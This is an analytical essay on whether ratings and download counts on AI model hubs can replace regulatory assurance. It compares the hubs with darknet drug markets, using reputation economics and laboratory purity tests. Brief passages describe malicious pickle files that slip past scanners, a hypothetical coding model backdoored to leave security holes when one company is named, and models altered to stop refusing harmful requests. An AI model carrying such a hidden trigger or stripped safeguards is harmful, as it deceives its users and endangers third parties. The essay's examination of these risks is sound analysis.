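# Can reputation systems substitute for regulatory assurance in open model distribution?

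## Darknet markets, model hubs and regulatory assurance

A reputation system collects users' judgements of sellers or products and shows them to other users, as star ratings do in online shops. Customers of ordinary shops also have considerable legal protection. If a new phone charger catches fire, for example, the buyer can sue or complain to a safety authority, regardless of the charger's rating. Users of darknet markets and model hubs have much less legal protection. Darknet markets are anonymous online marketplaces, mostly for illegal drugs, where cheated buyers can't turn to a court. Model hubs are websites where anyone can publish and download AI models. Courts can reach some of the publishers, but usually no authority examines a model before the public can download it.

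It is hard to tell from model hubs alone whether reputation can substitute for regulation there, because few people can determine whether a given model is safe. Drugs are easier to check, since a chemist can identify what a tablet contains. Chemists have analysed drugs that buyers ordered on darknet markets, so those markets are a natural test of how well ratings secure quality when the law does not.

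These AI models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their weights (the numbers produced by training), run the models and modify them. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot repair or withdraw the copies on other people's machines, as it could for every user at once if it kept the model on its own servers.

### A purchase on a darknet market

The pattern goes back to Silk Road, which ran from 2011 to 2013 and has had many successors. Buyers reach these markets through Tor, software that hides their location, and pay in cryptocurrency. *Online Illegal Cryptomarkets* (Haynie and Duxbury, 2024), a review of the sociological research, compares the interface to those of eBay and Amazon. Each listing shows earlier customers' written comments and numerical ratings.

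After the order, the market usually holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. The seller sends the parcel by ordinary post, and the buyer confirms receipt and leaves a rating. If the parcel never arrives or contains the wrong item, the buyer can open a dispute, and the market's staff decide who gets the money. The staff are as anonymous as everyone else, and nobody can appeal beyond them.

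In many markets, according to Haynie and Duxbury, buyers must enter a score before the transaction can close, though they can sometimes revise it once the product has arrived. Some scores may therefore come from buyers who have not yet opened the parcel, which would make the ratings weaker evidence about the drugs.

Haynie and Duxbury put the annual revenue of some darknet markets above $500 million and cite a United Nations estimate that online markets account for more than a tenth of the world's drug trade. They also report that purity and safety are in doubt because nobody inspects the goods, but that several researchers see feedback as a form of quality control, since a seller who depends on a good reputation has a reason to protect it. That reason weakens for a seller who plans to leave. In an exit scam, a seller or market operator with a good reputation takes customers' money and disappears.

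### What a model hub shows

Hugging Face runs the largest model hub. It had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crawl of the hub on 28 February 2026 that found 2,669,509 public models. By June, Hugging Face listed 2,977,069, a net gain of at least 2,500 a day, which is far more than any staff could test by hand.

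Anyone with an account can publish, including under a pseudonym or somebody else's name. In abdusahmbzuai's thread *Organization Verification* on Hugging Face's forum, one company complained that a stranger had registered its name and was using its logos. Someone replying for Hugging Face said that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and that the "Verified" badge confirms only that an organisation is who it claims to be. Nobody tests an organisation's models before granting it the badge.

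A model's page also carries a model card, a description written by the publisher, which Hugging Face intends to inform users of the model's limitations and biases. The page shows popularity signals too, which are counts or ranks based on user activity. The download figure covers the past 30 days. As Hugging Face explains in *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, by default a small configuration file, including requests that ask only for the file's header and transfer none of its contents. A company's server that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time, so the figure does not show how many separate users downloaded the model. Likes are clicks by account holders and accumulate over the model's whole life.

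Users can also sort models by a trending rank, which favours recent activity. Hugging Face publishes each model's rank and its likes from the past week, but not the formula behind the rank. On the June 2026 list, a small text-detection model with 287 downloads and 16 likes ranked above a Llama 3 model from Meta with about a million downloads and 4,600 likes.

Finally, the page gives a scan result. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time the publisher changes something, and the page warns visitors if any file looks unsafe. But Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found no public documentation of malware scanning for user-uploaded models on Kaggle, another widely used hub.

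Download and like counts fall short of darknet ratings, which normally come from people who have paid for the product and can give it a low score. A download may involve no person at all, and users cannot dislike a model. They can complain on its discussion pages, but this does not lower any number on the page. Wu and colleagues found that of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and above a minimum size, only 66,909, or about 7 percent, had two or more likes. Within that group, downloads and likes agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical order). On the June list, DeepSeek-R1 had ten times the likes of the smallest Qwen3 model but a quarter of its downloads.

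The owner of a hub decides which of these signals visitors see, and Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion and aims to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing that Fortune (2026) cited that month. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) that the purchase still needed regulators' clearance. The US Justice Department is asking whether it would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The inquiry concerns competition rather than safety, but it also bears on reputation, because Nvidia would control rankings that include many of its own models. By Huang's account, Nvidia is the largest contributor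 of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder.

### The parts of regulatory assurance

Regulatory assurance is confidence that rests on law. It has four parts, which a packet of painkillers from a pharmacy illustrates. The law sets a *standard* for how much active ingredient and how much impurity a tablet may contain. Inspectors and official laboratories provide an *independent check*, because they can visit the factory and test samples without the manufacturer's consent. *Liability* means that a manufacturer that sells bad tablets faces fines, prosecution or damages. The batch number on the packet allows a *recall*, in which the authorities take a faulty batch off the shelves and warn the people who bought it.

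The main attraction of regulation is that it does not depend on buyers noticing anything. A pharmacy customer does not need to know how regulation works or be able to tell a good tablet from a bad one. In practice, though, regulation is often incomplete. Manufacturers of many goods certify themselves, and inspectors may arrive only after an accident. Reputation systems should therefore be compared with regulation as it actually operates.

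A laboratory or platform can supply some of these parts without any law, and the result is private assurance. For example, Protect AI, a security company, scans the models on Hugging Face. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Somebody other than the publisher does the checking, but Protect AI decides for itself what counts as suspicious, and publishers aren't fined for a bad result. When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face posts a warning and advises the publisher to remove the file.

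Private assurance, such as a chemist's analysis of a tablet or a malware scan of a model file, also differs from reputation because it doesn't depend on users' opinions. If most files on a hub turn out to be clean, that may be entirely because of the scans rather than users' likes. Similarly, ratings may not be the only reason for any good drug quality on darknet markets, where buyers could sometimes consult laboratory results as well.

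### Three kinds of safety

"Safe" means at least three things when people say it of a model, and the evidence for one can be worthless for another.

**File safety** means that downloading and loading the model does not run harmful code on the user's machine. The standard example of the risk is pickle, a Python file format that many model publishers use. A pickle file holds instructions that the computer follows to rebuild an object when the file is loaded, so an attacker can insert malicious commands. Scanners look for these commands but miss some. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits reported that Hugging Face's scanners did not detect a malicious pickle file it had uploaded to a test page there. Newer formats help less than their names suggest. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools and settings that developers promote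 as secure, each of which allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. They also surveyed practitioners and found that such labels lead users to trust the settings anyway. Hugging Face's own advice, in *Pickle Scanning*, includes loading models from people and organisations one trusts, so users who follow it still rely partly on reputation.

**Behaviour safety** means that the model does what its publisher says and has no hidden harmful behaviour. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs except when a request names a particular company, in which case it leaves a security hole in the code. The file could pass every malware scan because it contains no malware, and the fault lies in the billions of numbers that make up the model's weights. An ordinary user might work with the model for a year without encountering the fault.

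**Misuse safety** means that the model does not give its users a serious ability to harm other people. The main worry is uncensored models, which somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. One probable example on Hugging Face's list in June 2026 was a variant of Google's Gemma 4 with "OBLITERATED" in its name, apparently a play on "abliteration", a common term for removing a model's refusals. It had 236,000 downloads in a month and 711 likes. Its file may be clean, and it may behave exactly as its publisher describes. Whether a model of this size gives anyone a serious ability to do harm depends on what it can do once it stops refusing, which the download count does not show.

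### How far the comparison holds

The case for comparing model hubs with darknet drug markets starts with the fact that customers of both have little legal recourse. A darknet buyer cannot sue. Someone who downloads a harmful model from a pseudonymous account can sue in principle, but must first identify the publisher, and open licences commonly disclaim every warranty. In both places, a seller or publisher with a ruined reputation can also easily open another account under a new name.

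Neither the drug buyer nor the model user can judge quality before use. Some qualities become clear afterwards, such as whether the drug has an effect or the model writes decent French. Economists call these experience qualities. Others, called credence qualities, stay hidden even after use. A buyer cannot taste a trace of contaminant, and a user is unlikely to discover a secret trigger by chatting with the model. If darknet market ratings turn out to track experience qualities but miss credence qualities, likes on model hubs would probably do no better.

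Unlike darknet markets, model hubs offer most of their models for free, so the platform has no payment to hold in escrow, and a publisher with a bad reputation loses no sales. Publishers may have other things to lose. A large company's reputation is probably worth more to it than any drug seller's is to the seller, and a researcher may be hoping for a job, but an anonymous account may have nothing similar to lose.

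Two tablets from one bag can differ, so a chemist's result strictly applies only to the tablet tested. Copies of a model file are identical, and anyone can confirm this by computing a short fingerprint from each. One careful examination could therefore serve a million users, provided that the publisher does not change the file afterwards and that users check the fingerprint. But exact copying also undermines recall, because a withdrawn model can keep circulating for as long as people upload it again, whereas a batch of tablets runs out.

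The gap is widest for misuse safety. The person who swallows a bad tablet is usually the person who bought it, and has good reason to warn others. But when a model helps its user defraud or injure someone else, the user is satisfied and the victim never visits the model's page. Weapons are a closer comparison than drugs for this kind of harm, because a five-star review of a gun helps only future buyers. Haynie and Duxbury note that some darknet vendors sell weapons as well.

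## When reputation can guarantee quality in theory

Losing a good reputation hurts a seller only if that reputation was valuable. Much of the economic theory of reputation is about how valuable it must be to guarantee quality, and the theory starts from a market in which no seller has a reputation.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as the example. Suppose each car is worth between nothing and $2,000 to its owner, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see the quality, every car could be sold to the benefit of both sides. If they can't, all cars must sell at one price, say $1,000. Owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them. The remaining cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners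 of the better remaining cars then withdraw them too and the average value falls in proportion, so no cars sell at any price. Akerlof therefore counts the honest business that never takes place as a cost of dishonesty, along with the losses of cheated customers.

Most models on a hub are free, so low prices don't drive careful publishers away. But Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge goods by the average of a group, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the group. If users can't tell two models apart, a publisher who spends a month looking for hidden faults will get no more credit than one who skips the work.

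### Repeat sales and the price of honesty

Akerlof expected that governments or private institutions might repair such markets. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied the simplest private remedy, in which a cheated customer doesn't come back. Their model has no courts or other outside enforcers, and its managers care only about money. Its other assumptions make reputation more effective, since all buyers learn at once that a firm has cheated, they never forget it, and the firm cannot return under another name.

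Even so, firms in this model cheat whenever competition has pushed the price down to cost, because they then have no future profits to lose. Buyers who want good quality therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The resulting profits should attract rivals until competition eliminates them. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete by spending on things that become worthless if the firm loses its good name, such as an expensive sign or heavy advertising, so a firm that cheats forfeits what it spent.

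Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. The 1980 working paper sets it at the interest rate per period times the cost saved by cheating. Suppose a tablet costs $10 to make properly and $4 to make at the lowest quality a seller can get away with, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The premium is then 10 percent of $6, which gives a price of $10.60. A seller who cheats once and leaves makes a profit of $6.60. An honest seller makes 60 cents now and in every later period, which is also worth $6.60 today, so the seller gains nothing by cheating.

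The premium is much larger when faults are hard to see. Shapiro mentions that buyers may fail to judge safety features even after purchase, and the formula for such cases divides the premium by the chance that they judge correctly. If buyers recognise a bad tablet one time in twenty, the premium rises from 60 cents to $12 and the price to $22, at which plenty of buyers would rather go without.

A legal minimum standard also reduces the premium. If an authority can keep every tablet that costs less than $8 to make off the market, a cheat saves only $2, and the price needed to keep sellers honest drops from $22 to $14. So in Shapiro's model regulation lowers the premium that reputation requires, which is a reason to doubt that the two are alternatives. But people who would have been happy with the $4 tablet can no longer buy it.

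Klein and Leffler's result also depends on a limit to how much a cheating firm can expand its output. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the result holds as long as the increase is no more than about 20 times what the firm would have sold honestly. Few factories could expand that much overnight, but a model publisher could, because copying a file costs almost nothing. One tampered model that reached the trending list might attract far more users than everything the account had published before.

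### Experience and credence qualities

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers discover the quality of a good by using it. They took this idea from Nelson (1970), who distinguished search qualities, which a shopper can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, such as whether a car repair was necessary.

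Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al., 2011). Some mean that the customer doesn't know what he needs, as with a repair. Others mean that the quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, and this meaning fits drugs and AI models.

Whether something is a credence quality depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons apparently operate less on people who can judge their advice. A drug buyer with access to a laboratory is in a similar position, as is a company that can afford to have specialists examine a model before using it.

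Dulleck and Kerschbamer also reviewed the conditions under which a market keeps expert sellers honest on its own. One condition is that either the customer can verify what the seller supplied or the seller is liable for supplying too little. Every model of credence goods they reviewed assumed one or the other, explicitly or implicitly. Mechanics who hand over the old part let customers verify the work, provided the customers know what the part should look like. A user who downloads an open model from a pseudonymous account usually can't verify what was supplied or hold the uploader liable.

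This distinction helps interpret the more optimistic work on darknet markets. *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, which analyzes cannabis listings on the second Silk Road market from late 2013 to late 2014, concludes that reputation was enough to make trade possible without the law. That is plausible where the strength of cannabis is concerned, because regular smokers can judge it within an hour and will soon want to buy again. They can't judge pesticide residue by smoking, so a brisk trade in cannabis isn't evidence about how much residue it contains.

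### The honesty condition

One inequality summarizes most of this. Suppose a seller earns π per period under a good name and would earn π₀ under a new one. Cheating once brings in an extra g immediately. With probability p, buyers discover the cheat and trace it to the seller, who must then trade under a new name from the next period on. A dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars to the seller today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

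A seller whom buyers catch loses π − π₀ in every later period. Seen from today, the loss is δ(π − π₀) for the next period, δ²(π − π₀) for the one after that, and so on, and the whole series adds up to δ(π − π₀)/(1 − δ). Because buyers catch the cheat only with probability p, honesty pays if

g ≤ pδ(π − π₀)/(1 − δ)

Let π be 100, π₀ be 20 and δ be 0.9. Getting caught then costs the seller 80 a period, which has a present value of 720. If buyers catch 90 percent of cheating, the expected loss on the right-hand side is 648, so a cheat worth 200 is unprofitable. If they catch only 5 percent, the expected loss is 36, and the same seller will cheat even though the reputation at stake is just as valuable. Cheating becomes profitable when the chance of detection falls below about 28 percent.

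That chance can be spread across many buyers. If each user of a faulty model has one chance in a thousand of noticing and reporting the fault, the probability that somebody reports it is about 6 percent with 60 users and about 63 percent with a thousand. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found something similar for ordinary goods. Even if customers judge quality imperfectly after use, better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. Popularity can therefore be evidence against faults that appear at random, but it is poor evidence against behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model's weights behind a secret phrase, because users who never type the phrase won't see that behaviour, however many of them there are.

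Low detection matters less if the seller has a great deal to lose. Suppose an AI laboratory's free models bring in paying customers and job applicants, and losing its good name would cost it $1 million a period. With the same δ and only a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the laboratory would still turn down any cheat worth less than $450,000. Cheating could mean skipping a safety test as well as planting malicious code, and g would then be the time and money saved. A company racing its competitors might well value a month's head start at more than $450,000.

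For an anonymous account that gives its models away, π may be close to zero, and π₀ no lower. The publisher then has nothing to lose, so the right-hand side is about zero even if discovery is certain. A few stolen passwords would be enough to make cheating profitable. Some anonymous publishers care about their names, but visitors to the page can't easily tell which ones.

The condition also applies only to deliberate choices by people who weigh what they could lose against what they could gain. A laboratory may value its reputation highly and still release a model with a fault that its staff missed. An intelligence service that plants a back door wants the access itself, so losing an account it opened for that purpose does not deter it.

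### Cheap pseudonyms

Klein and Leffler assume that someone who cheats can't return under a new name, but on darknet markets and model hubs they can. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much honesty survives when people can change their names this way.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the record attached to every name. In each period some players leave for good, and newcomers replace them.

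When players have permanent names, almost everyone cooperates, because a player who cheats can expect the next partner to retaliate. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid retaliation by returning as an apparent newcomer. In principle, the players could prevent all cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating permanently after the first offence. In practice, a single malicious player or one mistake would then end cooperation for everyone.

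A sturdier solution is to impose dues on newcomers. Established players take advantage of newcomers some of the time, so a player who sheds a bad record loses something by starting over. In the honesty condition, the dues lower π₀. Friedman and Resnick give the example of people who traded Magic cards online, where a newcomer dealing with an established trader had to send the card first. They also proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does appreciably better. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, the dues waste about 5 percent of what everyone could have earned, and most of the newcomers subject to them have done nothing wrong. Users of a model hub impose a kind of dues when they ignore uploads from accounts they don't know, which is sensible but makes it hard for a student with a good first model to find users.

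An entry fee would make names expensive more directly, but Friedman and Resnick doubted that one fee could suit everybody. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats would shut out poor newcomers. They preferred an intermediary that checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given community. Cryptography can prevent the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Publishers could then stay anonymous but couldn't start over under a new name, as long as they couldn't borrow other people's identities. This would be hard to set up on a darknet market, because drug dealers would have to prove their identities to the intermediary.

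*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2022) estimates what a new name costs a darknet seller. After Evolution, a large market, vanished in an exit scam in March 2015, many of its sellers moved to a rival, Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings. The paper matches the old accounts to the new ones through the encryption keys that sellers post for their customers. Prices fell by up to 9 percent on average, and recovered along with the ratings after about three months. The paper estimates that being recognized by buyers as a good seller is worth about $1,650 a week in revenue, but that the average seller who had to start again lost only about $4,800 in total.

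The honesty condition above treats the loss as permanent, so it overstates what such sellers have at stake. If the seller in the worked example could rebuild a name in three periods, a nine-in-ten chance of discovery would deter cheating only for gains up to about 176, instead of 648, and cheating for the gain of 200 would pay. The $4,800 figure may be too low for a seller who has cheated. The sellers who moved to Agora hadn't done anything wrong, and regular customers could recognise them by the same keys that the researchers used. A seller who had cheated would have to abandon the key and would lose those customers.

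### Sellers who are about to leave

A seller who expects to retire soon has fewer future sales to lose, which lowers δ in the honesty condition. Suppose the seller in the example comes to expect, in each period, only a 50% chance of still being in business in the next. Then δ drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and the largest gain from cheating that a 90% chance of discovery deters drops from 648 to 59, and to zero in the seller's last period.

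Klein and Leffler argue that reputation can't guarantee quality if everybody knows the date of a firm's last sale. Buyers will expect to be cheated on that date and will pay only for the lowest quality. The firm then has no reason to be honest in the sale before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Reputation can work only because buyers don't know the date. They accept that some sellers are about to leave the market and that some purchases will go wrong, and buying can still be worthwhile on average.

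A seller often knows its exit date before buyers do, and ratings earned over several years look the same the day before a planned exit as on any other day. Sales may hint at how likely a seller is to stay honest, because a firm that expects to grow has more to lose by cheating than one of the same size that doesn't, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. On a model hub, a seller close to exit might be a start-up that is about to run out of money, or a doctoral student who has finished the degree and lost interest in the account.

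### Six conditions

Taken together, these arguments suggest that ratings can secure quality if six things are true.

1. *Faults show after use.* They also need to show soon. In Shapiro's model the premium grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods that buyers take to notice.

2. *Users can trace faults to the seller.* If they can't, as Klein and Leffler note, the damage spreads over the whole trade and no single seller has much reason to avoid it. Publishers often build their models out of other people's, so a fault may come from a file that somebody else uploaded two steps earlier.

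3. *A good name is worth keeping.* It has to earn more than a new one, and go on doing so for long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

4. *The raters are real, and frank.* Friedman and Resnick assumed an accurate public record, but they mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because people feared getting the same in return. Fake praise does further damage, since a cheat who can buy likes needs less time to build up the next account.

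5. *The product stays the same.* A seller's reputation in Shapiro's basic model is simply the quality of the previous period's goods, which leaves room for one bad batch on the strength of a good one. A publisher can do the same by replacing a model's files while the page keeps its likes.

6. *The harm falls on those who rate.* If it falls on other people, satisfied customers may even praise the feature that does the damage, and the seller's good name then depends on keeping it.

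## Laboratory tests of drugs bought on darknet markets

A chemist can test a drug's identity (whether it contains what the seller advertised), its strength (the percentage of the drug in a powder, or the milligrams in a tablet) and its adulterants (other substances mixed in). If ratings are what keeps sellers honest, identity should be the most reliable of the three, because buyers soon notice a stimulant that has no effect. The absence of adulterants should be the least reliable.

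### Identity

Energy Control, a Spanish non-profit that analyses drugs for people who use them, opened its service to darknet customers in March 2014. It advertised on the forums of two markets, Silk Road 2.0 and Evolution, and charged €50 a sample. *Results of an international drug testing service for cryptomarket users* (Caudevilla, Ventura and colleagues, 2016) covers the 219 samples that arrived in the first year. Senders stated what they thought they had bought. The laboratory tested the contents, mainly by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies each component by the masses of its fragments. The main substance was the expected one in 200 samples (91.3%). Of the other 19, nine contained a different drug, seven contained an unexpected mixture, and three could not be identified with the laboratory's methods.

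Police purchases in Australia produced nearly the same figure. *How accurate are drug cryptomarket listings* (Barratt, Coomber and colleagues, 2024) reports laboratory results for 38 purchases that federal officers made from ten sellers on one market between April 2016 and June 2017. Thirty-five (92%) contained the advertised drug. One purchase sold as cocaine was methamphetamine, and two sold as MDMA contained N-ethylpentylone, another stimulant. Four of the 35 were "synthetic cocaine", a name with no fixed recipe, which the researchers counted as correct because they contained the usual mixture. Excluding those four leaves 31 of 34 (91%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 97%.

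A later set of Australian results looks worse. *Adulteration and substitution of drugs purchased in Australia from cryptomarkets* (Barratt, Ball and colleagues, 2024) covers 103 test results from a darknet forum called Test4Pay. People had bought drugs on darknet markets, mailed them to a testing service in Vancouver and published the results on the forum between September 2022 and August 2023. The researchers used the forum for these test reports, although RMIT University's press release, *More than 1/3 illicit drugs sold on the dark web*, describes the samples as "sourced from" it, as if it sold drugs. In 21% of the samples, the advertised drug was missing altogether. Drugs sold as MDMA, methamphetamine and heroin were consistently genuine, while substitution was most common in those sold as ketamine, the sedative alprazolam and the psychedelic 2C-B.

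The worst results concern new psychoactive substances, which imitate established drugs and are often not yet controlled by law. Jurásek, Čmelo and colleagues (2021), in *New psychoactive substances on dark web markets*, obtained nine samples from three sellers on Dream Market. Barratt and colleagues summarise the outcome as one correct sample out of nine, which is a little harsh because only five were sold under the name of a known substance. One of those five was correctly labelled, still far below nine out of ten. Three others were sold as new compounds, but two were known compounds under another name and only one was new. The ninth was an undeclared extra.

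So the old, popular drugs were mostly what sellers claimed, but other drugs often weren't. Buyers' ability to detect a substitution would explain this fairly well, since a regular user of cocaine knows what to expect, whereas somebody trying a new compound has nothing to compare it with, and one sedative can pass for another. Another possible explanation is that the darknet sellers believed what their own suppliers told them. Barratt and colleagues point out that ordinary websites also regularly sell new substances under the wrong names.

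### Strength

Sellers described a drug's strength much less accurately than its identity. The Australian police could not supply the listings they had bought from, so Barratt and colleagues searched a separate archive of the market's pages for listings from the same month with the same drug and weight, and a price within 10% of what the police had paid. They found a unique match for 23 of the 38 purchases. Sellers had stated a purity or dose in six of these listings, and in every case the buyer received less of the drug than promised, by 11% to 58%.

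Those six purchases came from only four listings. The police bought three times from a seller who advertised 95% cocaine and received powder that was 72% to 74% pure. The other three purchases were ecstasy tablets. One seller advertised tablets with 250 mg and 130 mg of MDMA in two separate listings, but they contained 104 mg and 70 mg. Another seller's tablet was advertised at 220 mg and contained 196 mg. Descriptions without numbers were no more reliable. Cocaine that one seller called the purest available was 58% to 66% pure, while another seller's "pure" cocaine tested at 95%.

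The overstated purity may not be fraud, because most sellers, like their buyers, don't know exactly what they have. Some economists call such products double experience goods. Barratt and colleagues doubt that many sellers own equipment that could measure purity. But if ignorance were the only cause, some listings should have understated purity, and none did. With four listings, that could be chance, since all four would be overstatements one time in sixteen if errors went either way equally often. Or sellers may have repeated a figure that someone further up the supply chain had inflated.

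Any buyer with scales can check weight, which makes it a useful comparison with strength. Of the 35 police purchases that contained the right drug, 26 were within 10% of the advertised weight or number of tablets, four were more than 10% over and five were more than 10% under, the worst being a cocaine parcel almost 40% short. None of the six stated strengths was accurate to within 10%. On the same market, with the same reviews, sellers therefore stated weights fairly accurately but overstated strengths, much as theory predicts when buyers can check one quality and not the other. But sellers own scales too, so part of the difference may come from what they could measure themselves.

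Other customers' experience of a listing can help a buyer see past an exaggerated description only if the listing keeps delivering the same product. The police bought more than once from six listings, and the most alarming pair of purchases was heroin from one seller. The packet from April 2016 was 73% pure and the one from May was 18%. A user accustomed to the weaker powder who then took the same weight of the stronger would receive four times the dose. In this case the stronger batch came first, which is the safer order, but the listing's wording did not distinguish the two batches.

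The other five listings varied less. Three packets of cocaine from a single month were almost identical (72% to 74% pure), probably because they came from one wholesale batch. A second cocaine listing fell from 68% to 56% in a month, and a third from 66% to 59% and then 58% over half a year. Methamphetamine stayed at 80% for three purchases and then dropped to 71% and 69%. Two samples from the second heroin listing were 48% and 46% pure. Rhumorbarbe, Staehli and colleagues bought drugs from Swiss sellers on Evolution and also found purities that differed from the listings (*Buying drugs on a Darknet market*, 2016). Their one repeat order of cocaine was similar to the first, according to Barratt and colleagues.

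A review therefore describes a batch that the next customer may not receive. A jump like the one in the heroin can happen within a month, which is less time than a seller needs to build up a good rating, but seventeen purchases from six listings are too few to show how often it happens.

### Adulterants and fentanyl

Many samples that contained the expected drug also contained something else. In Energy Control's first year, 141 of the 219 samples (64.4%) contained the expected drug and no adulterant, almost the same share as Test4Pay's 65%. Neither figure can be applied to darknet drugs in general, because both depend heavily on which drugs people send in. All 39 of Energy Control's MDMA and LSD samples were unadulterated, but only 53 of the 103 cocaine samples were. About two-fifths of the cocaine samples contained levamisole, a worming drug that Caudevilla and colleagues list among the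 adulterants that raise the risk of dangerous reactions. On Test4Pay, only four of 19 cocaine samples were pure cocaine, and two contained no cocaine.

The two laboratories also differ in what they can detect. The Vancouver service uses test strips for fentanyl and benzodiazepine sedatives, and infrared spectroscopy, which tends to miss ingredients that make up only a few percent of a powder. Some samples it reported as clean may therefore have contained small amounts of other substances.

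Small amounts matter most in heroin, because it may contain fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about a hundred times as potent as morphine. Two milligrams of fentanyl would probably kill. *Fentanyl and fentanyl analogues (1)* (Caudevilla, Carbón and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 67 samples of supposed heroin from darknet markets that reached Energy Control between 2015 and early 2018. Sixty-two contained at least some heroin, so over 90% again contained the advertised drug. Purity ranged from 2% to 89%. Eleven samples, about one in six, contained a chemical relative of fentanyl, most often ocfentanil. Five of the eleven contained no heroin, only ocfentanil with caffeine and paracetamol, so every misidentified sample in this set was of the most dangerous kind. The laboratory could not measure how much of the fentanyl-type drug each sample held, because it lacked pure reference samples.

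In one case Energy Control could also see the seller's record. A Spanish customer sent in a gram of heroin bought on the biggest darknet market at the time, and it contained cyclopropylfentanyl. The seller averaged 4.78 out of 5 across 350 ratings, and the market's statistics showed 217 heroin deliveries between January and March 2018. Yet 40 of the 153 written comments mentioned extreme potency or suspected fentanyl. Another seller, whom several customers had linked to the ocfentanil mixture, still had 4.6 out of 5 and the label "trusted vendor".

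Buyers had evidently noticed something, and some had guessed what it was, but the average score hardly reflected it. This may be partly because many heroin buyers want a very strong effect. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* lists smell, texture, potency and ease of dosing among the attributes that darknet customers discuss as "quality". A customer who gives five stars for potency may be rating the effect of the contaminant. But Energy Control tested only one sample from this seller, so nobody knows how many of the 217 deliveries were like it.

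Test4Pay reported no fentanyl in any of its 103 samples, although one contained a nitazene, from another family of very potent synthetic opioids. The absence of fentanyl offers only limited reassurance. Even if the samples had been drawn at random from the market, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance of missing a contaminant present in nearly 3% of parcels. Most of the samples were also of drugs in which these opioids are less of a concern.

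It is reasonable to suspect that rare contaminants are the least controlled, but this has not been properly measured. The heroin figures support the suspicion. Fentanyl-type adulterants were uncommon in Europe's street heroin at the time, according to the 2018 report, yet ten of the eleven contaminated samples came from European darknet sellers. But people who felt a strange effect had a particular reason to send in the rest of the drug for testing, which would inflate the one-in-six figure.

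### Darknet and street drugs

Good test results for drugs from a darknet market are weak evidence that its ratings work if street drugs are just as good. The darknet cocaine that Energy Control tested looked better than street cocaine. It averaged 71.6% purity, against 48% for 589 samples from the Spanish street market in 2014, and 51.5% of the darknet samples contained nothing but cocaine, against 14% of the street samples. Caudevilla and colleagues warn against treating this as a formal comparison. Only 42% of the darknet samples came from senders in Europe, and nobody recorded where the drugs originated.

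*Comparison of strength and adulteration between illicit drugs obtained from cryptomarkets* (Coney, Peacock and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers 62,596 samples that people submitted to Energy Control or the Dutch national testing service from 2016 to 2021. Most came from offline sources. The counts on a poster by Coney and colleagues add up to 2,749 darknet samples, or 4.4% of the total. The researchers adjusted for year and testing service.

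Their results are odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the third column below, a ratio above 1 favours the darknet, because it means darknet samples had higher odds of containing the expected drug. In the fourth column, a ratio above 1 counts against the darknet.

| Drug | Samples, darknet / offline | Contains the expected drug | Contains adulterants | Strength of darknet samples |
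|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA tablets | 833 / 35,232 | 2.10 (1.28–3.43) | no difference reported | slightly lower |
| MDMA powder | 522 / 5,657 | 2.64 (1.55–4.51) | 0.53 (0.33–0.86) | higher |
| Cocaine | 543 / 10,876 | 3.65 (1.98–6.71) | 0.66 (0.55–0.79) | higher |
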